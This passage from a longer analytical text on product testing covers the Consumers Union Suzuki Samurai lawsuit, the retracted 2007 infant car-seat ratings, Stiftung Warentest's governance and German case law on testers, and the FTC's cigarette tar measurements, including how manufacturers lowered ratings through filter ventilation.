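Consumers Union replied that Denison was a disgruntled employee whom it had fired for poor work (The Auto Channel, 1997). But Consumers Union damaged its own credibility when five employees swore that a celebratory remark on the test video was Denison's, and one of them later admitted that he had made it himself.

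The magazine's better defence was that its original article had described the clean runs, Pittle's swerve and the new positions of the cones. Judge Kozinski, who sided with the magazine, argued that a tester who suspects a hazard should look for the conditions that cause it to appear. He compared the Samurai to a clothes dryer that occasionally catches fire. If standard loads caused no fire, he argued, a sensible tester would try more flammable fabrics, and buyers would learn something useful if one dryer caught fire and the others did not.

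Kozinski was right that changing the course was legitimate, but he did not consider the number of runs. Counting the runs up to each tip-up, the Samurai made 24 on the short course and tipped in four, or one in six. The Trooper made four runs and hit cones in three. A vehicle that tipped in one run out of six would get through four runs without tipping about 48 per cent of the time (5/6 to the fourth power). This comparison is rough, since speeds and drivers varied, but the Trooper's four runs were too few to show that it was safer. If Consumers Union had fixed the number of runs for each vehicle in advance, Suzuki could not have accused it of stopping when it got the result it wanted.

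Later tests gave the magazine better support. Consumers Union said in The Auto Channel's *Jim Guest President, Consumer Reports Comments on 9th Circuit Opinion* (2003) that it had tested 136 SUVs, minivans and pickups on the short course since 1988 and judged only three "Not Acceptable". These results make it unlikely that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of car safety, was right to suggest in 1988 that the procedure could probably roll any light utility vehicle.

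NHTSA's other criticism, that the result depended on the driver's skill and could not be reliably repeated, was harder to answer, and Britain's Department of Transport agreed with it. The two sides also disagreed about accident statistics. NHTSA counted six fatal rollovers per 100,000 Samurais on the road, against 19 for the Ford Bronco II. Consumers Union replied with figures from another NHTSA database, in which 64 per cent of the Samurai's single-vehicle accidents in 1986 were rollovers, a higher share than for any other SUV. The rate per vehicle depends on how far and how fast people drive, and the share of accidents depends on which accidents enter the database. A 1992 report by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety gave the Samurai a lower rollover rate than many other SUVs. The track tests are fair evidence that the Samurai was unusually easy to tip in one violent manoeuvre, but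 the evidence that it rolled over more often on the road is much weaker.

The trial judge dismissed Suzuki's case in 2000. The Ninth Circuit reinstated it by two votes to one because it thought a jury could reasonably conclude that Consumers Union had rigged the test, though the court did not itself find this. It also faulted the magazine for never answering the criticism about drivers. When the full court refused to rehear the case, eleven judges dissented, and Kozinski warned that a trial would mean "the death of consumer ratings". He cited a newspaper report that by September 1999 Consumers Union had spent more than $10 million defending itself against Suzuki and Isuzu. Isuzu had brought a similar suit over a later Trooper, and a jury found for Consumers Union in 2000.

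The Supreme Court declined to intervene in the Suzuki case, and the two sides settled in July 2004, so no court ever decided whether the test was fair. The Auto Channel's *Suzuki and Consumers Union Agree to Settle Lawsuit* (2004) gives their joint statement. Suzuki received no money. Consumers Union stood by its test but conceded that readers may have misunderstood the word "easily", which referred only to the severe turns on its course and not to routine driving. Both sides promised not to mention the test in advertising or fundraising.

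By then NHTSA had moved some way towards Consumers Union's position. In 2000 Congress ordered the agency to develop a rollover test with moving vehicles, which the magazine had long wanted. NHTSA considered the magazine's manoeuvre but chose simpler ones, and by 2004 it was using robotic controllers to reduce differences between drivers.

### The infant car seats

The magazine's worst error came from crash tests that an outside laboratory ran for it. American law required infant car seats to withstand a 30 mph frontal crash, but NHTSA tested cars at 35 mph from the front and 38 mph from the side. *Consumer Reports* decided to test 12 seats at the higher speeds. On 4 January 2007 it announced that ten of them gave poor protection. Consumer Reports (2007) described seats twisting violently or flying off their bases, and one test threw a dummy 30 feet across the laboratory.

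NHTSA examined the data and found that the side tests had simulated a car being struck at more than 70 mph, Claims Journal (2007) reported. For the same mass, an impact at 70 mph carries about 3.4 times the energy of one at 38 mph. When NHTSA repeated the test at 38.5 mph, the seats stayed in their bases, according to CBS News. Consumer Reports (2007) said it received NHTSA's information on the night of Tuesday, 16 January, and the following morning. It withdrew the report on Thursday, 18 January, two weeks after publishing it, and wrote to nearly six million subscribers to apologise.

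The frontal test results were also a problem. The magazine had reported that seven seats failed to protect dummies in that test. NHTSA did not object to how the magazine had run it, but no seat left its base when the regulator repeated it, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. *Consumer Reports* had also asked for a recall of the Evenflo Discovery because it failed even at the legal test speed of 30 mph. Evenflo said that Discovery seats it had bought at random passed all 17 of its own tests. In March the magazine withdrew both the recall request and the "Not Acceptable" rating because regulators disputed how it had evaluated the seat.

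The Bangor Daily News reported that more than 100 worried parents called NHTSA's hotline on the evening of the original report. The magazine had reminded readers that any seat was better than none, but it had also told them that most seats would fail in a crash that many of them could have withstood.

Consumers Union hired a former head of vehicle safety research at NHTSA and a former president of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety to find out what had gone wrong. They mainly blamed its decision to design the side test without much outside advice. The magazine had relied on its long experience of frontal tests and followed its policy of keeping government and industry at a distance. That policy was meant to protect its judgement, but it also cut the magazine off from people who might have caught the mistake.

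Consumer Reports promised to consult outside experts on major new protocols, disclose every use of an outside laboratory and look harder at results that conflicted with real-world data. When it introduced a new frontal crash test for infant seats, Consumer Reports (2014) said it had studied crash data from NHTSA and its Canadian counterpart and consulted other safety experts. It kept control while taking this advice, since it still bought its samples and set its own ratings.

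### What the ratings did to prices

The car-seat error provided an unusual test of whether ratings influence buyers. It is usually hard to tell whether a good rating raises sales or the product would have sold well anyway. The faulty 2007 ratings were unrelated to what buyers already believed about the seats, so if prices followed the ratings, the ratings were the likely cause.

Uri Simonsohn, a professor at the Wharton business school, studied how the report affected auction prices in *Lessons from an "Oops" at Consumer Reports* (2011). He collected 5,471 online auctions, from the three months before the report and the three months after it, of six types of seat that the magazine had rated in both 2005 and 2007. Four of the seats had fallen in the ratings and two had risen. Knowledge at Wharton, the school's magazine, reports that each place gained or lost moved the average auction price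 by about 3 percentage points. A seat that dropped four places, the average move, lost about 12 per cent of its price.

When *Consumer Reports* withdrew the ratings, prices returned almost immediately to their earlier levels. Simonsohn had expected some lasting damage, because laboratory studies in psychology show that people often keep using information after learning that it is false. Only the price of the Evenflo seat did not recover, and the magazine had not yet withdrawn its finding that this seat failed at 30 mph. Simonsohn took this as a sign that buyers were distinguishing the invalid findings from a valid one. They may instead have been paying less for the Evenflo seat because of a finding that the magazine also dropped, in March.

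This is good evidence that buyers respond to ratings, but it covers only six products and a wrong result that stood for two weeks. The retraction was also far more prominent than most, with 118 stories about it in a database of local newspapers, compared with 51 about the original report. A notice at the back of a later issue would probably not have restored prices so quickly.

Evidence from other products is weaker. The Samurai's sales collapsed after its rating, but the press had already reported its tendency to roll over. A student thesis, *The effect of Consumer Reports' auto ratings on US car sales* (Buelsing, 2007), found that ratings affected sales of 2005 models. Such a comparison has to separate the effect of a rating from that of the car's quality, a problem Simonsohn largely avoided.

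### Products that change after the test

Unlike car seats, laptops and modern cars can change after they are sold, because manufacturers can send them new software. In December 2016 *Consumer Reports* declined to recommend Apple's new MacBook Pro because its battery life was erratic. Across three models, a charge lasted from 3.75 to 19.5 hours, according to iClarified's *Consumer Reports to Retest MacBook Pro After Apple Identifies Safari Bug* (2017).

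The battery test has a laptop load web pages repeatedly. The testers used a hidden setting meant for website developers to switch off the browser's cache, which stores copies of pages already visited, so that the laptop would load each page in full every time. Apple investigated with them and found that the setting triggered a bug in how the browser reloaded icons. Apple said the testers consistently got the expected battery life with normal settings, according to MacRumors' *Consumer Reports Retesting MacBook Pro Battery Life* (2017).

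Few buyers would switch off the browser cache, so Apple had some reason to complain. *Consumer Reports* replied in Fortune (2017) that its test was meant to control as many variables as possible, not to imitate a person's day. Laptop Mag, which runs its own battery tests, agreed with switching off the cache, since a person who visits hundreds of different pages cannot load them all from stored copies. Artificial settings can still expose real faults, and this one exposed a fault that Apple had not known about.

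Apple corrected the bug and *Consumer Reports* tested again. The three models now averaged 18.75, 15.25 and 17.25 hours, and the magazine recommended them, according to MacRumors' *Consumer Reports Reverses Course, Recommends MacBook Pro Following New Testing* (2017). However, the magazine ran the retest on beta software that most owners did not yet have, and it acknowledged that the correction might not help owners who had complained of poor battery life in ordinary use. Laptop Mag measured only about 9 to 10.5 hours on the same three models, and in its tests a different model lasted longest. A battery-life figure should therefore be reported with the test protocol and software version.

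In May 2018 *Consumer Reports* withheld its recommendation from the Tesla Model 3, largely because the car took 152 feet to stop from 60 mph. That was 7 feet more than a full-sized Ford pickup needed (Fortune, 2018). Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, promised a correction, and on 25 May the company began sending owners new software for the anti-lock brakes. After the update, the magazine's car stopped in 133 feet, the distance Tesla claimed, and *Consumer Reports* recommended the car on 30 May. Jake Fisher, its director of auto testing, said that in 19 years and more than 1,000 cars he had never seen a remote update improve track performance (The Auto Channel, *Tesla Model 3 Gets CR Recommendation After Braking Update*, 2018).

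These two cases show that a published test can change a product, and they show it more directly than any sales figures. Both companies knew exactly what the testers had measured, and owners who never read the magazine got the corrections too. It is less certain that owners benefited as much as the improved scores suggest. Musk described the braking gain as applying to "repeated heavy braking events", which are more common on a test track than on the road. Repeating the original test could not show how much a driver would gain in a single emergency stop.

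Tesla's quick correction was good for drivers, but it made the first braking figure out of date within days. A later update could make the second figure out of date just as quickly, and might lengthen the stopping distance without Tesla announcing it. *Consumer Reports* could discover this only by keeping a car, installing the updates and measuring again.

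## Stiftung Warentest and German law on product tests

Consumers Union kept manufacturers at a distance and made its worst mistake partly because it lacked outside advice. Stiftung Warentest, Germany's best-known product tester, gives manufacturers seats on its advisory bodies and shows them the measurements of their products before it publishes a grade. For almost sixty years it also took money from the federal government. Either arrangement could compromise a tester, so its independence depends heavily on the rules that limit what officials and companies can do with their access.

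### A foundation outside the ministry

Konrad Adenauer's government announced in 1962 that West Germany would have a neutral body for product tests. Industry associations fought the plan because a bad public verdict could drive away a brand's customers. Parliament went ahead, and in December 1964 the state set up Stiftung Warentest as a foundation under private law. Its employees therefore work for the foundation, not for a ministry. It has published a magazine of test results since 1966.

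Stiftung Warentest's *Satzung* (2014), the foundation's statutes, divides control among three bodies. An executive board of up to three people runs the foundation and authorises publication. A seven-member supervisory board appoints the executives and can inspect any of their papers. An 18-member advisory council comments on planned tests. Six of its members come from consumer organisations and trade unions, six come from business, and six are independent experts. The Deutscher Bundestag, the federal parliament, described the same three bodies in a 1970s paper, so the basic design has lasted about half a century.

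Although Stiftung Warentest is a foundation, the government kept considerable influence over it. The government appoints all seven members of the supervisory board, normally from a list of at least 14 names that the advisory council draws up. It also formally appoints the council and must consent to any change to the statutes. It may send a non-voting observer to the meetings of both bodies. No clause allows a minister to order a test, stop one or change a grade. The supervisory board can dismiss an executive only for a serious reason, such as a breach of the duty to be neutral. Allen Astin had no such protection when the Secretary of Commerce asked him to resign over a battery additive in 1953.

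The government could also have used funding to put pressure on the foundation. The statutes forbid the foundation to carry commercial advertising, paid or free, and the federal government made up for the lost income with an annual grant. A minister who disliked the tests could not interfere with them but could have argued for a smaller grant the next year. The government gradually removed this danger by building up an endowment that the foundation may not spend, which stood at €75 million at the start of 2012. Stiftung Warentest's annual report, *Jahresbericht 2023* (2023), states that the endowment was then complete and that 2023 was the last year of federal money.

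The foundation now depends on income from its investments and its readers. Average sales of its main magazine fell from 438,000 copies an issue in 2014 to 312,000 in 2023. Good investment returns helped, as did income from paid online content, which rose by 15 per cent in 2023 to €8.3 million.

Stiftung Warentest also licenses its logo to manufacturers, who pay to print a good grade on the packet. This carries a risk Consumer Reports avoids by forbidding such use, but it spreads the results to shoppers who never buy the magazine and lets the foundation attach conditions to how companies quote it. The public seems to trust the foundation despite the risk. The foundation's *Wie unabhängig kann Wissenschaft sein* cites a 2007 survey in which 74 per cent of Germans had high or very high trust in its work, although the survey predates the present licensing system.

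### From a market survey to a grade

In 2023 the foundation ran 133 product tests and 72 service tests. For the service tests, trained staff often pose as ordinary customers. One of the product tests, a comparison of cordless lawnmowers, is a useful example because part of it went badly wrong.

A test begins with a proposal, which may come from readers, staff or market research. The executive board must describe the plan to the advisory council in writing at least 18 days before the council meets. If the council objects, the board can bring the plan back to another meeting. A second objection needs written reasons and the support of three-quarters of all council members, or 14 of the 18. Even then, the supervisory board can allow the test by a unanimous vote.

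The council's six business members cannot block a test without eight votes from the consumer representatives and independent experts, and those twelve cannot block one without help from business. The foundation's English website describes the council's power as a veto, which is roughly right for the council as a whole but wrong for any group in it. The industry federation BDI, which names two of the business members, still values this power. *Spielraum der Industrie bei Waren- und Dienstleistungstests der Stiftung Warentest*, BDI's 2011 guide for companies, urges them to send precise objections in time for their representatives to raise them.

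Staff then survey the market, decide which products to include and draft a protocol. They discuss the draft with a panel of three to ten specialists, which should include at least one person nominated by each of the three groups on the council. An engineer from the lawnmower industry, for example, can point out that a proposed measurement makes no sense for a certain type of blade. The panel advises on which features matter to buyers, how to measure them and roughly how to grade them, but the foundation makes the decision.

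Stiftung Warentest says on its website that its staff buy the samples anonymously. Outside laboratories do the measuring to the foundation's specifications, and the manufacturers also receive the protocol. In the mower test, the laboratory ran the machines in an endurance trial meant to simulate ten years of use. One caught fire, destroying the test rig and several mowers that had not yet gone through the trial. Nobody could establish the cause because the battery had burned to a charred block. The foundation published the other results on schedule and gave no grades for durability. Some mowers could cut more than three times the area others could on one charge, and three of the ten with rotary blades earned a "good".

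Before grading, the foundation sends each manufacturer the objective data on its own product. The company can then point out errors, such as the laboratory weighing the wrong model or misreading a scale, but there is no draft grade yet to bargain over. The procedure is lighter than section 6(b) in the United States, under which a company can ask a court to block the release.

The foundation waits until then to weight the results and decide the grades, which are "very good", "good", "satisfactory", "adequate" and "unsatisfactory". Staff check the article against the data before publication.

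### How a failed criterion changes the ranking

A grade combines measurements with opinions about how much each one matters. In an invented example, a tester marks a garden shredder on a scale from 0.5, the best, to 5.5, the worst. Anything up to 2.5 is at least good, and anything from 4.6 is unsatisfactory. Shredding counts for 50 per cent of the grade, handling for 30 and safety for 20. The shredder gets 1.6 for shredding, 1.8 for handling and 4.8 for safety, so its grade is 0.5 × 1.6 + 0.3 × 1.8 + 0.2 × 4.8 = 2.30. With these weights, it is at least good overall even though its safety is unsatisfactory.

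| Shredder | Shredding | Handling | Safety | Weighted grade | Grade if unsatisfactory safety caps it | Weighted 40/30/30, no cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.6 | 1.8 | 4.8 | 2.30 | 4.80 | 2.62 |
| B | 2.0 | 2.6 | 3.0 | 2.38 | 2.38 | 2.48 |
| C | 2.8 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 2.44 | 2.44 | 2.32 |

The same laboratory measurements produce a different winner under each of three grading methods. On the simple average, A wins despite being dangerous. If a shredder with an unsatisfactory safety mark cannot get a better overall grade than that mark, A drops to last place and B wins. If the tester drops that rule and moves ten percentage points of weight from shredding to safety, C wins.

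The cap makes sense for a machine that can injure its owner, because an average would let fine shredding make up for a lost finger. But the cap also makes the overall grade extremely sensitive near the threshold. If A's safety mark were 4.5, its weighted grade would be 2.24 and it would be rated good. At 4.6, the cap would make it unsatisfactory. A difference of one-tenth of a mark, which could easily come from measurement error, would worsen the overall result by more than two whole grades. A tester that uses caps therefore needs its most reliable measurements for the criteria that trigger them.

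A maker of compost shredders took a case about this rule to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest court for civil cases. The foundation had rated the machines unsatisfactory on safety and lowered their overall grade to match. In March 1987 the court rejected the company's claim in full. It also ruled that the foundation could demand more than the national technical standards require, because the private institute that writes those standards has no public authority.

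### Makers who change the product and change it back

Anonymous purchase does not help if the manufacturer has temporarily improved everything in the shops.

The Local's *Firms 'tweak formulas temporarily for ratings'* reported the foundation's 2012 disclosure that some makers of detergents and foods improved their recipes before a test, then went back to the old ones once they had the grade. Holger Brackemann, the foundation's head of testing, said that orange juice had also caused concern. The report named no brands and gave no measurements, so it is impossible to tell how common the practice was. But the foundation had little reason to invent a story that made its own grades look less reliable.

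The manufacturers could prepare because the foundation's rules gave them warning. Business members of the council hear about a test weeks before it begins, and their colleagues sit on the expert panel. Both groups must keep the plans secret until publication, and anyone who deliberately breaks this rule must lose their seat. But members may consult specialists in their own industry for technical advice. Asking a detergent chemist about stain removal could reveal that a detergent test is coming. The exception is hard to remove, because panel members who could consult nobody would give worse advice.

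Mixing a new batch of detergent is also much faster than redesigning a washing machine. The problem is therefore worst for products that companies make continuously, sell quickly and can alter without changing the label. Unlike a defeat device, which detects the test itself, this trick relies on people in the company who know the test date and change what they sell around that date.

In response, Brackemann said the foundation would now announce only that it was preparing to test juices, without specifying which kind. The foundation had already shortened the notice period from 24 days to 18 in its statutes of January 2008, a change that BDI (2016) described as important for suppliers. The 2014 statutes also allow the executive board, in exceptional cases, to keep a test from the council altogether if there is good reason to fear that notice would distort the results and the supervisory board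 agrees. The executive board must then tell the council and convene the expert panel as soon as the danger has passed, and in any case before the magazine's editorial deadline.

However, a panel that first meets shortly before publication can catch a mistaken interpretation but cannot improve a measurement the laboratory has already made. The foundation has to decide whether a manipulated product or a badly designed test is the greater concern.

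The national federation of consumer organisations wanted more frequent tests and random sampling. Buying the same detergent again six months after publication would expose a company that had switched back, and the panel would not need to know. The federation also wanted to limit how long companies could advertise an old grade. In 2012 many were still quoting results from 2008, though their products might have changed since for innocent reasons.

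### Ski bindings and the right to be wrong

The foundation's legal position rests on a lawsuit over its test of ski bindings, the devices that release a skier's boot in a fall. Its magazine published the comparison in November 1969, and a leading German manufacturer sued. The company argued that there were no established scientific principles for judging bindings and that the foundation had tested with limited means. It also said the testers had departed from their original protocol and chosen an unrepresentative set of products. The company mainly wanted the court to stop the foundation from distributing the results.

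The Federal Court of Justice ruled against the company in December 1975. According to BDI's guide, the court set three requirements for a lawful product test. The tester must be neutral. It must be competent, which includes choosing suitable methods and following a fair procedure. It must also be objective, by which the judges meant that it must make a genuine effort to get the right answer, even if the result turns out to be wrong.

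A tester that meets these requirements has considerable room for judgement. It chooses the criteria, and a manufacturer cannot overturn a grade by showing that other criteria would also have been reasonable. The methods and conclusions need only be defensible ("diskutabel" in the court's word), meaning that an informed person could argue for them. The judges feared that testers would otherwise give up, since every comparison involves choices that the losing company can attack.

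A tester breaks the law if it deliberately misjudges or misrepresents a product, if it picks competitors to make one company look bad, or if its methods or conclusions cannot reasonably be defended. But a company cannot claim compensation because the tester was too generous to a rival or left out an even worse product.

The legal basis is freedom of expression, which the courts weigh against a company's right to carry on its business undisturbed. German judges usually treat a test grade as an opinion, even though it rests on measurements. This gives the tester much of the protection that Consumers Union had in the Bose case. But the American rule depends on what the publisher knew or recklessly ignored, so it would protect an honest but incompetent tester. The same tester could lose in Germany, where the courts consider whether the test was done competently.

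The foundation seldom lost in court. By 2011 no court had issued a final judgment ordering it to pay damages. BDI told its members that suing was usually pointless and expensive, though it had every reason to encourage them to sue. It advised them to first approach the foundation, which in BDI's experience dealt openly with justified complaints, and to aim for a better result in the next test. In a 1998 ruling on diet products, a Berlin court even allowed the foundation to set stricter requirements than the law, provided that readers could see why.

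### A chocolate flavouring and a smoke alarm

Two later cases show the limits of the margin of judgement. BDI's guide had told companies that false statements of fact were unlawful, but that they would "extremely rarely or never" find one in a product test because the courts classed the results as opinions. A chocolate maker found such a statement within three years of the guide.

In late 2013 the foundation graded Ritter Sport's whole-hazelnut chocolate unsatisfactory. The chocolate contained piperonal, a flavouring that smells like vanilla, and the packet listed only "natural flavouring". The foundation wrote that the piperonal was chemically produced, which would have made the label misleading, and lowered the overall grade because of the label. Ritter denied this and presented its supplier's assurance that the flavouring was natural.

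The laboratory had found piperonal in the chocolate but had not determined how the compound was made. The foundation inferred a synthetic origin because it did not believe that a natural process could supply enough for industrial use. A regional court in Munich issued an injunction in January 2014, and the higher regional court upheld it that September. The judges thought readers would take the statement as a test finding, and the foundation could not support it.

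The foundation could decide how severely to penalise a misleading label, but it could not assert that the label was misleading on the strength of an inference. The case again shows the weakness of a cap, because a single unproved claim brought down the whole grade through a criterion unrelated to how the chocolate tasted.

In the second case, the foundation tested smoke alarms in 2020 and graded one made by the German company Pyrexx unsatisfactory. Years later it withdrew the grade because unsuitable test conditions had put the alarm at a disadvantage. Pyrexx sued for damages and won in the Frankfurt regional court in 2025. According to Euro Security's *When tests become a matter of market power* (2026), a commentary in a security trade publication, the higher regional court confirmed in spring 2026 that the foundation was in principle liable for the consequences of a flawed test, but only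 for its own mistakes and not for those of the outside laboratory.

Liability "in principle" establishes who is responsible but leaves open how much they owe. Pyrexx would still have to show which sales it lost because of the grade, which is hard to do for one company's alarms. Simonsohn's study of infant seat auctions does show, however, that a mistaken grade can measurably lower prices.

How far the ruling changes German law depends on what the judges meant by "flawed". *Frankfurt Higher Regional Court*, a summary by the law firm MTR Legal, describes a standard under which the procedure must be appropriate, comprehensible and "error-free". Taken literally, this would abandon the ski-binding ruling, which required a competent effort. No tester could meet it, since every laboratory makes mistakes. Both decisions fit a narrower reading, in which a tester loses its protection when it uses test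 conditions that a competent tester would have recognised as unsuitable. Euro Security's account supports this reading because it emphasises the foundation's own misconduct.

The foundation's exemption from liability for a laboratory's mistakes is harder to judge. Euro Security, which generally sympathises with manufacturers, accepts that unlimited liability could have paralysed product testing. But outside laboratories take nearly all the foundation's measurements, following its instructions. A manufacturer hurt by a bad measurement may have to seek compensation from a laboratory with which it has no contract. It will also have to establish whether the instructions or their execution caused the error, and the foundation and the laboratory hold the documents that would show this. The ruling also gives the foundation less reason to check a laboratory's work, because it has less to lose from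 a careless laboratory than it would if it ran the test itself.

### When the state publishes the list itself

All these cases concern a body that can rely on freedom of expression. A ministry cannot, because constitutional rights protect citizens against the state, and this difference became important after a wine scandal.

In 1985 inspectors found diethylene glycol, a toxic chemical used in some antifreeze, in Austrian wines and some German ones. Producers had added it to make cheap wine taste sweeter and fuller. Germany's federal health ministry published a list of the contaminated wines and their bottlers. Some of the bottlers went to court, arguing that no statute authorised the ministry to name them and that the list interfered with their freedom to carry on their trade.

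The Federal Constitutional Court rejected their complaints on 26 June 2002. It held that companies in a market have no constitutional right to be protected from accurate, factual information that helps buyers choose, even if the companies lose sales. The government may supply such information without a specific statute as part of its general responsibility for dealing with public concerns, but the court attached conditions.

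- The publishing authority must be dealing with a matter that falls within its responsibilities, and must respect the division of powers between the federal government and the states.
- The information must be correct. If the facts are still uncertain, the authority may publish only after investigating as carefully as the circumstances allow, where possible after hearing the companies concerned. It must tell the public what remains uncertain.
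- The wording must be factual and restrained, without disparaging remarks or judgements based on irrelevant considerations.
- If the information turns out to be wrong and still matters to buyers, the authority must stop spreading it or correct it.
- The authority may not use publicity as a substitute for a ban or another measure that would require a statute.

The wine list passed because it reported what the laboratories had found in identified wines and warned readers that the same bottler might also be selling uncontaminated wine under the same name.

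Under the ski-binding standard, the foundation may publish a debatable grade if it worked competently and in good faith. A ministry has a duty to be correct, and good faith helps it only where it has investigated properly and admitted its doubts. It also has much less freedom to express an opinion. It could safely publish a table of measured glycol levels, but if it graded wines from "very good" to "unsatisfactory", it would have to defend the weight it gave each criterion as a proper exercise of public power. The German state set up the foundation under private law in 1964, and so obtained a tester that could make those judgements and defend them as free speech.

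Many constitutional lawyers thought the wine ruling was too generous to the government. They objected that an official warning can destroy a business as thoroughly as a ban, whether or not the warning is true. If accurate information never counts as an interference with the company's rights, the authority does not have to show that naming the company was proportionate.

The court moved some way towards the critics in March 2018, when it examined a law that requires food inspectors to publish serious violations by named businesses. It treated such publicity as equivalent to an interference with the company's freedom to trade, which therefore needed a justification. The judges accepted the law's purpose but found it unconstitutional that the law set no deadline for removing entries from the internet, since a restaurant could still lose customers years after correcting a violation.

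## The US government's cigarette tar and nicotine figures

The German constitutional court lets a ministry name products if its information is correct and factual. From 1967 the US government carefully measured the tar and nicotine in cigarette smoke and published the results by brand, but for the next four decades the figures misled many smokers about what they were inhaling.

Tar is the particles in smoke, apart from water and nicotine. In the 1950s each cigarette manufacturer measured tar in its own way and advertised low figures, so nobody could compare them. In 1960 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices advertising, got the companies to agree to stop advertising the figures. It reconsidered after the Surgeon General concluded in 1964 that smoking caused lung cancer in men. In 1966 the Public Health Service said that cigarettes with less tar were probably less harmful.

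Peeler's *Cigarette Testing and the Federal Trade Commission* gives the FTC staff's account of what followed. In 1966 the FTC told manufacturers that they could advertise tar and nicotine figures if they used one standard method and made no health claims. The FTC's own laboratory was ready by mid-1967, and the agency reported the results to Congress. In 1970 it proposed a rule that would have put the ratings in every cigarette advertisement. It suspended the plan when five large manufacturers and three small ones agreed among themselves to print the ratings in their advertisements, which meant that the industry paid to publicise the government's figures to smokers.

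### How the machine smoked

Harold Pillsbury, who worked in the FTC's laboratory from the start, describes the procedure in *Review of the Federal Trade Commission Method for Determining Cigarette Tar* (1996). An independent firm bought two packs of each variety in 50 places around the country and posted them to the laboratory, where the postmarks confirmed that they came from different places. Staff took two cigarettes at random from each pack and kept them for at least 24 hours at a fixed temperature and humidity.

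A machine with 20 openings then smoked them. It took a two-second, 35-millilitre puff from each cigarette once a minute until the butt was down to 23 mm, or to 3 mm beyond the paper wrapped around the filter, whichever was longer. The cigarette then burned through a string, which flipped a switch and stopped the puffing. A pad collected the particles, and staff weighed them and subtracted the water and nicotine to get the tar. Each published rating was an average for 100 cigarettes. On every run, at least four openings held cigarettes with known yields as a check on the machine.

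The puff settings came from Ogg, a government tobacco chemist who had watched people smoke in offices and on trains, sometimes with a stopwatch. One man lit a cigarette and forgot it behind his newspaper, and another puffed furiously through an argument. Ogg found no average smoker, so he chose settings that seemed reasonable. Researchers at the American Tobacco Company had proposed the same puff in 1936. Ogg based the butt length on measurements of butts from ashtrays in hotels and restaurants.

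The FTC accepted that no machine could copy human smoking, since "no two human smokers smoke in the same way". It preferred a fixed procedure that treated every brand alike and any laboratory could repeat. Guerin writes in *Sensitivity of the Federal Trade Commission Test Method to Analytical Parameters* (1996) that the FTC considered how people smoke but mainly wanted an accurate and reproducible result.

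The published figures distinguished between cigarettes more finely than was useful. British tables included advice to ignore differences of 2 mg of tar. The FTC rounded each result to the nearest milligram and gave no such advice, so a company could advertise a small advantage that made no difference to health.

### How the ratings fell without the smoke

Between 1968 and 1997, the average tar rating of the cigarettes Americans bought fell by 44 per cent, from 21.6 mg to 12.0 mg. *Cigarette Design* (Kozlowski, O'Connor and Sweeney, 2001) explains how manufacturers achieved this. Some of their methods reduced the tar measured by the smoking machine much more than the tar a person inhaled. The machine stopped just short of the paper around the filter, so lengthening that paper left more tobacco unburned in the test, though a smoker could still burn it. Faster-burning cigarettes also got lower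 ratings, because the machine took only one puff a minute and so took fewer puffs before they burned down.

The most important method was ventilation. Manufacturers put rings of tiny holes in the filter, usually 11 to 15 mm from the mouth end, which let in air with each puff. If 40 per cent of the machine's 35-millilitre puff is air, only 21 millilitres are smoke. Across 32 American brands, the share of air ranged from zero to 83 per cent.

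Smokers addicted to nicotine tend to make up for the missing dose, a response called compensation. They may take bigger or more frequent puffs, smoke more cigarettes, or cover some of the holes with their lips or fingers, often without knowing the holes are there. The ratio of tar to nicotine in smoke is fairly constant, so smokers who make up the missing nicotine also take in the missing tar.

A cigarette that Kozlowski and colleagues tested in 1980 shows how quickly this can happen. The machine measured its tar with the holes open, then with half of them taped over, then with all of them taped. The other two rows in the table are calculations that assume tar rises in proportion to the volume of smoke.

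| How the cigarette is smoked | Tar |
|---|---|
| Standard machine puffs, holes open | 4.4 mg |
| Standard puffs, half the holes covered | 7.0 mg |
| Half covered, and 45 ml puffs instead of 35 ml | 9.0 mg (calculated) |
| Half covered, 45 ml puffs, and 14 puffs for every 10 by the machine | 12.7 mg (calculated) |
| Standard puffs, all holes covered | 12.6 mg |

A smoker who covers half the holes and puffs moderately harder than the machine therefore gets nearly three times the rated tar, about as much as if the cigarette had no holes. Such puffs are ordinary, since smokers across 32 studies averaged 43 millilitres per puff and 34 seconds between puffs, compared with 58 seconds for the machine.

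Researchers disagree about how often smokers cover the ventilation holes in cigarette filters. In two studies, tar stains suggested that smokers had covered the holes on 53 and 58 per cent of used filters. Tobacco industry scientists tested the filters of 900 British smokers for saliva and found signs of covering on only 15 per cent, but this method misses holes covered with dry fingers. Covering the holes also matters less for some brands. In one experiment, smokers who covered the holes of a Marlboro Light with their fingers took in no more carbon monoxide than those who left them open. Air made up only 23 per cent of a puff from that brand, so a smoker could make up the difference with a puff of about 45 millilitres. For a brand with 83 per cent air, the puff would have to be 206 millilitres, which is too large to be comfortable. Smokers of the lowest-rated brands would therefore have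 to cover the holes or take many more puffs.

This was test-specific design on a large scale. Unlike some later diesel cars, the cigarette did not need to detect the test, because people drew on it differently from the testing machine. Tobacco companies understood this well, and their internal documents discuss a cigarette's "elasticity", meaning how much more smoke it gives a person who draws harder.

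### The Barclay dispute

In January 1981 Brown & Williamson launched Barclay, which it advertised as "1 mg tar" and "99% tar free". Within six months Barclay had more than 1 per cent of the American market. Most filters mixed air with the smoke before it reached the mouth, but Barclay's carried the air through four separate channels that opened beside the smoker's lips.

Its two largest competitors, R.J. Reynolds and Philip Morris, complained that smokers' lips blocked the channels, while the machine left them open. Philip Morris paid an independent laboratory to test the claim. Smokers puffed on several brands, first with a protective tip that kept their lips off the filter and then without it. Without the tip, dilution hardly changed for the other brands but fell by about a third for Barclay. In a similar test by Reynolds, Barclay's dilution fell by almost half.

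The FTC asked three outside experts to review the evidence. They estimated that Barclay's rating should be between 3 and 7 mg, and in June 1982 the FTC decided to withdraw the official figure of 1 mg. Brown & Williamson sued the same day and obtained an order that kept the FTC from publishing its notice for nine months. The company then removed the words "FTC method" from its advertisements but kept advertising 1 mg, which it attributed to "a recognized method". The FTC sued the company in July 1983.

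Brown & Williamson's main defence was that the whole rating system was misleading. Its consultant had measured cotinine, a substance the body makes from nicotine, in the blood of 800 smokers. The smokers' cotinine levels differed by only 30 to 40 per cent between brands whose nicotine ratings differed by a factor of seven.

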